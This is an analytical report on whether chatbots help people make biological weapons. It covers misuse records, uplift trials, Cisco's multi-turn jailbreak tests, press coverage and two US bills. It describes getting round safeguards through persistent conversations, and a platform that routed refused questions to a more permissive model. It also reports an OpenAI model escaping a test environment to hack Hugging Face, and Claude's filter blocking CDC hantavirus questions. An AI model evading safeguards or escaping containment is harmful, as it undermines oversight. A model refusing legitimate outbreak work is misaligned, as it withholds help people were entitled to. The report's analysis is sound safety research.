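The most obvious case to question is that of the user who spoke of harming family members. OpenAI's reviewers may have had good reason to think the remark was part of a story or a test, but their reasoning does not appear in any of the retellings. A threat against a relative falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but police deal with such threats every day. Since most of the questions concerned poisons, the referral rule may matter more for ordinary violence than for biological weapons.

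### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's rating?

The Decoder, citing the Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. The Next Web reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 "High" and mentions no reduction. Both reports could be true, since OpenAI may have rated GPT-5 "High" and lowered the rating later. OpenAI's own documents help but don't settle the question.

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 reasoning model to reach the High level, Fortune (2025) reported. In GPT-5, released on 7 August, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model, the successor to o3, took the harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names only the reasoning model in its statement about the High rating. As with ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution.

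OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published on 12 November 2025, states that the company was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry and was keeping the corresponding safeguards. A public downgrade of GPT-5 before that date is therefore very unlikely. OpenAI could have lowered its internal assessment of GPT-5 without announcing it, or lowered it later in the autumn, but by then GPT-5.1 was replacing GPT-5.

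The fast models offer another possible explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) calls that model the first Instant model to be treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so earlier ones must have lacked at least one of the two ratings. If they lacked the biology rating, a source could have correctly told the Journal that the model behind most ChatGPT conversations had a lower rating, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for a downgrade of GPT-5 as a whole. No source confirms that this happened. It also fits poorly with the November addendum, which covers both the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5.1 and applies the High rating to "GPT-5.1" without distinguishing between them.

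The published record supports The Next Web's version for the reasoning models and gives no support to The Decoder's, although it can't rule out an internal decision. The distinction between fast and slow models matters less now because OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models in August 2026, including one for free users, and treats them all as High.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, most of it unrelated to biology. The biological part describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

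| Case | The scientist's work | Why Anthropic was concerned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant application for making a virus spread better and evade immunity | Military research institute | Filter blocked the requests; Claude later helped edit research documents |
| 2 | Experiments on how a virus adapts to mammals | Pandemic potential; hidden identity and location | Filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
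| 3 | Grant application on how certain viruses evade immunity | Results could help strengthen a virus as well as weaken it | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| 4 | Catalogue of venom components and software for improving them | Could yield harmful compounds as well as medicines | Work went largely unhindered |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Scientist told Claude to keep descriptions vague | Work went largely unhindered |

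The press described these cases as misuse that Anthropic had "blocked", as in ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). "Blocked" is accurate for the first requests in case 1, but in cases 3, 4 and 5 Claude did much of what the scientists asked, and Anthropic acted against the accounts afterwards. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for using Claude from countries where it is not offered, so those bans do not mean the company judged the research dangerous.

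In cases 4 and 5, the filter worked as designed. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, and these users were specialists working on new compounds, largely with medical aims. Anthropic concludes that filters alone aren't enough in such cases, and that only users it has vetted should get the most capable biological tools.

Case 2 is better evidence that filters help. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the stronger models' filters would have blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical assistance with data analysis, ideas and study design. However, Anthropic sold the service, and outsiders can't reproduce its estimate without the conversations.

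Case 1 shows that a ban may achieve little. The scientist's request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers and hid their locations. The platform's developer had set it to use a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The operator returned within days after Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network.

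Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse. The search would not have found the kind of user the Journal described, a private individual asking about poisons, because it covered only activity linked to state institutions.

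### What the records cannot show

The largest gap in the records is users' intent. According to 이, it is not known whether the ChatGPT users were preparing crimes or seeing how the chatbot would respond. Anthropic had far more context, but its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company doesn't know whether the research in case 1 was meant for weapons (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the document before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, but nothing Anthropic published establishes that.

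Even a scientist's honest explanation might not reveal whether the work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A chatbot company that read every message from such a researcher would find no sign of a weapon. It might notice the researcher's institution or an effort to disguise the work, but both are only indirect evidence. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) rightly quotes Anthropic's caution that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat "currently uplifted by Claude".

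Records also contain only what a company detects. If OpenAI identified 300 people and its monitoring catches 90% of such users, it missed about 33. If its monitoring catches 10%, it missed about 2,700.

A company could estimate the missing number by running two detection methods independently and comparing their results. Suppose one method finds *n*₁ users, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* users appear in both lists. The estimated total is then:

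total ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m*

If an automated system finds 200 users, human investigators find 150, and 100 are on both lists, the estimated total is 300. The two methods together found 250, so about 50 went undetected. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is too low, however, when both methods tend to miss the same people, and a careful attacker would try to avoid both. The estimate would therefore work best for careless users, who are probably less worrying.

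A company can also measure how often bad answers occur in a random sample of traffic. OpenAI did this for other harms before releasing GPT-5.6. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It predicted about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. Dangerous biological answers are presumably much rarer. If they occurred once in ten million turns, a random sample of a million turns would contain none about 90% of the time, so the method would need very large samples or a way to find the relevant conversations first.

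Some misuse leaves no usable record. The users of the platform in case 1 reached Claude partly through services that do not retain conversations, and developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of users. The account in case 3 belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A large company with good monitoring may well report more misuse than a careless competitor because it searches more thoroughly.

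OpenAI's records can show that someone received an accurate answer, but not whether that person then bought materials, tried anything or lost interest. A police inquiry might have found out in the ChatGPT cases, but no one referred them to the police. The retellings of the Journal's article mention no attack or attempted attack by these users. Evidence that people acted on a chatbot's advice has tended to come from sources other than company records. Pearl cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack.

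## Whether chatbot answers help people make biological weapons

Jailbreaking a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon only if the answer is correct, it adds to what they could have found in books or online, and they have the materials, equipment and laboratory skill to use it.

An expert can check whether an answer is correct by reading it. To find out whether it adds anything and whether people can use it, researchers run trials in which one group works with AI and another has only the internet. The simplest measure of uplift is then the risk ratio:

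risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

### The New York Times transcripts

Three months before the July demonstration, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed making or spreading biological weapons. The newspaper got the conversations from scientists, some of whom test products for AI companies.

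David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for a developer he agreed not to name. He said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask" about both altering and releasing a pathogen. The developer then added safeguards, which Relman considers insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A third scientist, who asked not to be named, received 8,000 words of laboratory instructions from Google's Deep Research tool. He said they contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

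The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find making a virus easier than turning it into a weapon. Neither judgement implies that a beginner could have carried out the plans.

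All three developers replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that Esvelt's Gemini conversations came from an earlier model, and that its biologists had found them harmless and based on public information. It said its newest models would not answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for the 8,000 words of instructions. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need to act.

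The reply about public information is the weakest of these. A chatbot that collects scattered facts, leaves out the wrong ones and explains the rest can save a person months of work, even if every fact was already online. The reply about older models holds only if people can no longer use those models. When the Times asked Claude about one agricultural threat, Claude refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Sanderford said Anthropic had designed Claude to suggest older models because they are less likely to provide harmful information.

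Sanderford's distinction is harder to dismiss, because one cannot tell from a transcript whether anyone could act on it. Even a criminal case may not settle the matter. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor accused of preparing a toxin for an Islamic State attack, and a lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that the information was already accessible online. Whether the chatbot made a difference depends on how far the doctor would have got without it.

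### Tests against virologists

AI models overtook specialists in early 2025 at answering written questions about laboratory problems. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting questions like those a virologist might put to a colleague. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for virologists working within their own fields. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

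The virologists' score seems low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick all the true ones and no others. A random guess would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or use AI.

A model's score doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave computer-based problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had AI models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without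 AI and 27.7% with it, slightly above the experts' score.

The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of problems, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats that figure. But the figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), rather than the share of right answers. Accuracy still rose substantially, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

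Novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone. On one molecular biology test, the novices scored 25.3% and the models 49.2%, so the novices' answers missed much of the information the models could supply. Novices with AI also did no better than those without it on a long virology design problem for which both groups received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, although some models also refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a section. If they are right, part of the uplift on other problems came from finding the right public source quickly, which is a further reason to doubt that public information is harmless.

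The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and concludes that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The figure can't support so broad a conclusion, because participants were answering test questions, many of which a model could reasonably treat as ordinary science, and those who didn't mention a problem may not have tried to get past a refusal.

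### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

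The AI group had access to the leading models of summer 2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with the safety filters switched off, so its members were roughly like someone who had already got past a chatbot's filters.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because only nine people succeeded, the results are compatible with a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

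Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, far more than did. Outside forecasters also expected too many successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

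Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

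Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Those with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation for the low success rate. Their team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before the practical work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which required only a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as requesting the right components, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that they went on to use the wrong ones.

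Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with components or a method that could not have worked. Twelve of the other 29 succeeded, or 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the models' wrong advice seems to have prevented many successes that a better model might have made possible.

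Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but no published trial has yet tested this by having beginners use the newer models in a laboratory.

### Planning trials and newer models

Researchers can study planning faster and more safely than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a study of 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon ran the study with specialists from Nemesys Insights, testing a leading model before its release. Some participants used the model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote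 a plan with a search engine and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each had been written.

The biological part involved about 139 people and showed no material uplift, the least of the four kinds of weapon. Only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's criteria, and Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters until it no longer met them. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones, so a smaller benefit in biology could have gone unrecorded. Nobody could test whether any of the plans would have worked.

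A newer trial, reported in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), is too small to add much evidence. It tested whether an early version of the company's Beam model helped novices plan better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. The trial covered only one pathogen, and the result was not statistically significant. Its comparison is also narrower than those in the other trials, because a model that helps no more than Kimi K3 could still help much more than a search engine. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

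| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | First half of 2025 | Computer-based problems | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Summer 2025 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 139 non-experts in the biology part | Unnamed Amazon test model | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
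| Reflection | A small group of novices | Beam and Kimi K3 | Written plans | No statistically significant difference |

Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying than these results. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The September judgement is compatible with Sanderford's reply in April, because it concerns what the model is capable of, while she was talking about particular answers from a product with safeguards. It is also compatible with the Active Site trial, whose models were more than a year older.

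### How much hands-on skill matters

Even with perfect instructions, a person still has work to do by hand. Researchers call the part of a skill that is hard to write down "tacit knowledge", and they disagree about how much protection it gives.

Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a US Department of Defense laboratory, compares a virus to a fine Swiss watch. He asked the Times whether an amateur could take such a watch apart and put it back together. He offers only this analogy and his professional experience as evidence, but the Active Site trial supports him. After up to 156 hours in a laboratory, 94% of the participants had not finished the core tasks, even though the researchers had given them advantages an attacker would lack by supplying the materials and equipment and simplifying some of the work.

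*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey, argues that models can convey in words much of the skill needed to make biological weapons. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce dangerous viruses. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about making a virus and judged the guidance accurate.

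The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can succeed at difficult technical work, but it involved chemistry, not living material. Nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey held the conversations themselves and knew enough to judge the replies, whereas many novices in the Active Site trial followed wrong advice from newer models. Even if a model has the knowledge, a beginner may be unable to get it out or notice when an answer is wrong.

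Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) make a more careful case in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which groups laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. The SecureBio scientists, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international bioengineering competition each year.

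Students have teachers, however, and their courses use procedures that others have already got working. The Active Site trial is a better test of what people can learn alone, and it partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But almost no one completed the full sequence. The disagreement is therefore about whether a dangerous result requires only skills like cell growing or also the ability to work out why something failed. The trial cannot settle that, because wrong advice, lack of skill and lack of time all contributed to the failures.

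The two sides agree more about people who already have training. Palacios said he was concerned about experienced people using AI, and Kuhn had the same group in mind. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, specialists are likely to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with problems, while experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. All four trials in the table recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about the people who most worry these virologists.

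### What Cisco's success label leaves out

Cisco's success label does not show whether a biologist would have found an answer correct or usable. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the same problem in biosecurity testing in general, where results can be a poor estimate of real-world risk.

In the biological part of the Amazon study, 96% of the plans written with AI involved at least one conversation in which the model gave scientific or technical instructions. Experts rated the instruction as equal to an expert's or better in only 19% of cases. Yet the plans were not materially better than those written with a search engine, so even the stricter expert rating would have been a poor guide to uplift. A label like Cisco's is closest to the 96% figure, because it records that the model provided something it should have withheld.

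The label can also miss help that matters. Zhang and colleagues found that people with AI corrected major errors in their answers much more often than people without it, and suggest that these corrections may account for more of their improvement than the models' explanations. A chatbot could point out a mistake in someone's laboratory plan without writing anything a judge would recognise as forbidden, so the conversation could count as a failed attack.

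## How companies, experts, the press and lawmakers responded

Most of the public reaction in the summer of 2026 was to The Wall Street Journal's account of real ChatGPT users, and much less was to Cisco's work. No developer appears to have publicly responded to Cisco's findings about its own models, and no evidence links the bills then before Congress to either Cisco exercise.

### What the developers said

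When Cisco published the May report, Cybersecurity Dive asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for comment. None responded immediately, and none seems to have replied since.

AI companies could have disputed Cisco's argument, as Cybersecurity Dive summarises it, that they assume a model is safe if it can fend off malicious prompts one at a time. That claim is too broad, because Amazon researchers ran the five-turn study that Cisco cites, and Anthropic designed its newest filters to read a reply in the context of the whole conversation. Cisco makes a narrower and stronger complaint when it points out that customers mostly see single-prompt scores, which would not warn them that a model like GPT-5.4 is weak in longer conversations.

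In its general reply to the Journal in July, OpenAI also said that it evaluates its models for safety before release, Pearl reports. Its claim that it can "identify and disrupt" attempts to get harmful biological information is consistent with the Journal's reporting. OpenAI identified and banned the users, but it didn't address in its reply that some had already received detailed answers.

The secondhand accounts of the July demonstration include no reply from Anthropic or Google. Both companies had defended their products in April, when The New York Times showed them transcripts. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in September, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, but it did so in response to the five cases it had investigated itself, not to Cisco's work.

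### How the story changed in the retelling

The Next Web's headline applied the May report's 88% figure to biological weapons. Vivek's headline for Digital Trends describes chatbots as "coughing up bioweapon recipes" and easy to manipulate. The summary beneath it says that persistent conversations could push them past their safety barriers, which suggests that manipulating them may not be easy.

CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) focuses on whether OpenAI should have told the police about its users. It mentions the July demonstration in one sentence, without naming Cisco, and says the researchers needed "about five" turns. That sounds more like an average, whereas The Next Web's "within five" is a maximum.

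The experts' verdict on the ChatGPT conversations changed more from one outlet to another. The Journal says the experts found only "some" of the exchanges "deadly accurate". The Next Web uses "dangerously accurate" and keeps "some" in its introduction, but its main text says the experts examined some of the conversations and found the information in them dangerously accurate, as if the verdict covered everything they read. CybersecAsia opens by reporting that hundreds of users asked for instructions and that ChatGPT provided "detailed, workable answers", which suggests that all of them got one. Further down, it uses both "some" and "deadly accurate", but this doesn't independently confirm the Journal's wording, because CybersecAsia credits Gizmodo, which published Pearl's article, for part of its account.

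Dropping "some" matters more than changing the adverb, because readers of the looser versions would guess that several hundred users received accurate answers.

The Next Web also overstates what a separate incident showed. In that incident, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The article presents the hack as proof that models can override their constraints "in both cyber and biological domains", but describes nothing biological about it.

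Pearl took the calmest view. According to the line under the headline, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. Pearl cites the report that Boko Haram members asked a chatbot about jumping motorcycles, which a good manual would probably have explained just as well. The example doesn't apply easily to biology, where beginners need feedback on their own mistakes, which a book cannot give. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues better supports Pearl's view, because AI did not help more novices finish, although the trial used models from 2025.

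Pearl expects the comparison to change because other companies can train cheap open-weight models on a leading model's answers, and anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. Pearl suggests that attackers could get uncensored versions of today's most worrying models in about two years. If so, the information available from open-weight models will remain a problem after jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude have stopped being one. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots add a new risk or only make existing information easier to find. It also mentions a study that found terrorist groups already use every major chatbot and jailbreak them when necessary.

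The OECD's monitor of AI incidents went further than any of these articles by labelling the story, which concerns ChatGPT's answers to users rather than Cisco's tests, an "AI Incident" and listing death and injury among the types of harm. According to the explanation on the page, the chatbot's answers "have been verified as accurate" and users could potentially act on them. But the retellings describe nobody who was hurt, and the monitor has a separate "hazard" category for events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. The OECD marks the explanation as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view, so the label adds no evidence about the danger.

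### Cisco's advice and what it sells

Cisco says its rules for publishing success rates, delaying new models and reviewing large gaps need no new tools. It also wants developers to document how settings such as a reasoning mode affect safety.

The rule for delaying a model covers only hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which leaves a serious gap for biological weapons. A new model could become much more likely to discuss weapons and still pass, unless the change also showed up in one of the three attack templates the rule covers. A developer worried about rare but catastrophic misuse would do better to set a separate, stricter limit for the few worst subjects, even if their current rates are low.

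Cisco recommends adding protection outside the model and sells such protection in AI Defense. To its credit, it published its sample sizes, margins of error and limitations, and several possible criticisms of the May report depend on numbers Cisco supplied.

Other testers also support the general idea. SecureBio found that OpenAI's biology filters stopped requests that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise have answered. But OpenAI built those filters for its own model and for one kind of danger, so their success is weak evidence that a general product from another company would work. The May tests show that outside protection could be useful, but they didn't compare any model with and without it, so they don't show that AI Defense provides that protection. Cisco could test this by repeating the attacks with AI Defense on, and with a competitor's filter for comparison, and reporting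 how many harmless requests each one blocked.

Even an excellent product of this kind would do little about biological weapons. A bank that adds a filter to its customer-service chatbot protects only that chatbot, and someone looking for weapons information can use a different one. The most important safeguards are therefore those the developer applies to every customer.

Cisco also points to a gap in regulation. The risk guidelines of the American standards agency NIST and Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act both call for testing against deliberate attacks, but neither specifies whether the tests should use single prompts or whole conversations.

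### Did Claude block disease investigators?

Tighter safeguards can obstruct the people who fight outbreaks, and the July coverage included an apparent example. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Digi.no says the CDC was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship and that Claude refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen".

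The outbreak was real, and Stobbe (2026) reported on it for the Associated Press in *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say* in early May, while the ship, the MV Hondius, was on its way to Tenerife. The refusals are harder to verify. Neither The Next Web nor Digi.no quotes the CDC or Anthropic about them, and both probably took the episode from the Journal, so the two reports amount to one source.

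An ordinary user's complaint makes the story more plausible. In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, someone posting as pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how to develop a hantavirus vaccine. The filter paused the chat with a notice that it "occasionally" stops safe conversations and an offer to continue with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The question didn't contain the word "pathogen", so if the post is accurate, the filter reacted to the subject rather than to one forbidden word, and Digi.no's explanation is probably a simplification.

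The CDC episode therefore probably happened in some form, but its effect on the outbreak investigation is unknown. The accounts omit how many researchers it affected, how long it lasted and whether the researchers could switch to another model. If they could, as pell could, the refusals may have been more of a nuisance than an obstacle to tracing the outbreak.

The case supports vetted access more than it supports weaker filters. A public health agency is easy to identify, and a developer could give it a less restricted model without changing what everyone else can ask. Guerra, an expert interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), proposes a similar approach for biological data. Large public efforts would produce the data needed to cure diseases, and tiered access would let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse. Vetting is harder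 for independent researchers and small laboratories, which have the same needs as the CDC but less proof of who they are.

### Two bills in Congress

News accounts of the Journal's investigation mention two bills that would create new duties for AI companies. Both were already before the House of Representatives when the Journal published its article on 25 July.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. Digi.no dates the bill to May, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that it went to committee on 25 June. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House in July.

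| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers that the Commerce Department designates | Companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop |
| Events covered | Dangerous capabilities, stolen models, attempts to evade control, and near misses | Loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
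| Time to report | 7 days | 15 days |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Latest known stage | House Energy and Commerce Committee | House Homeland Security Committee |

Moran's bill is more relevant to biological weapons. It would require developers to report any capability that could materially help people who otherwise could not obtain or use such weapons to do so, if the help is great enough to endanger national security or public safety. The developer would have to know or reasonably believe that the model could provide that much help, so a successful jailbreak alone would not require a report. OpenAI's definition of a High rating is close to this standard, so giving a model that rating might oblige the company to report it. OpenAI could argue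 that it has sometimes applied the rating as a precaution, without firm evidence of the capability.

The bill also covers near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it, for example because the user lacked the skill or the intention to cause harm. Some of the ChatGPT conversations might qualify, if ChatGPT gave an accurate answer about a weapon to someone who could not use it. The conversation with the user who spoke of harming family members is less likely to qualify, because the danger has to be serious for national security or the public.

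Even when the bill applied, OpenAI would report to the Commerce Department, which could decide whether to pass the information to the police. Congressional leaders would hear of the most serious cases within 48 hours of the department receiving a report. The bill exempts the reports from public disclosure and bars officials from using them to regulate the company or penalise it for the incident. Those protections should make companies more willing to report, but would also leave outsiders knowing little more than they do now about how often safeguards fail.

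The kill-switch bill is less relevant to chatbot answers. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a power to slow or shut down any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the bill would let the government give such an order only after determining that one of the listed kinds of incident had occurred. A chatbot's explanation of how to make a weapon would not qualify unless, perhaps, someone used it to kill at least ten people. The bill also excludes structured testing, which probably includes Cisco's exercises. A shutdown order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

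Cisco's findings do not appear to have influenced either bill. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office attributes the first to the growing autonomy of AI systems, including their ability to evade oversight. For the second, Lieu's office cites the Hugging Face break-in and the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. The reference to biological weapons in its announcement comes from Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, an organisation that backs the bill, who warned that leading systems would soon give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. Neither bill would require developers to publish multi-turn test results, which Cisco had asked for in May.

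Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the current session ends in early January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. LegiScan lists no action on Moran's bill after its referral in June. Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it this session. If that fails, he will be better placed to try again because he has won the fourth-ranking position among House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January.

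### The letter on DNA orders

AI industry leaders have also signed a joint letter asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check orders for sequences that could help create a dangerous pathogen, according to CybersecAsia. CybersecAsia presents the letter as a response to attempts to get weapons information from chatbots, but gives no date or signatories and doesn't connect it to Cisco. It is unclear whether Congress has acted on the request.

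The proposal has an advantage over better refusals because a check on orders works the same way whether the buyer learned from a jailbroken chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. It also suits the AI companies, since the legal duty would fall on someone else. But most of the ChatGPT users' questions were about poisons, and checks for the genetic sequences of pathogens would do little to stop an ordinary poisoning.
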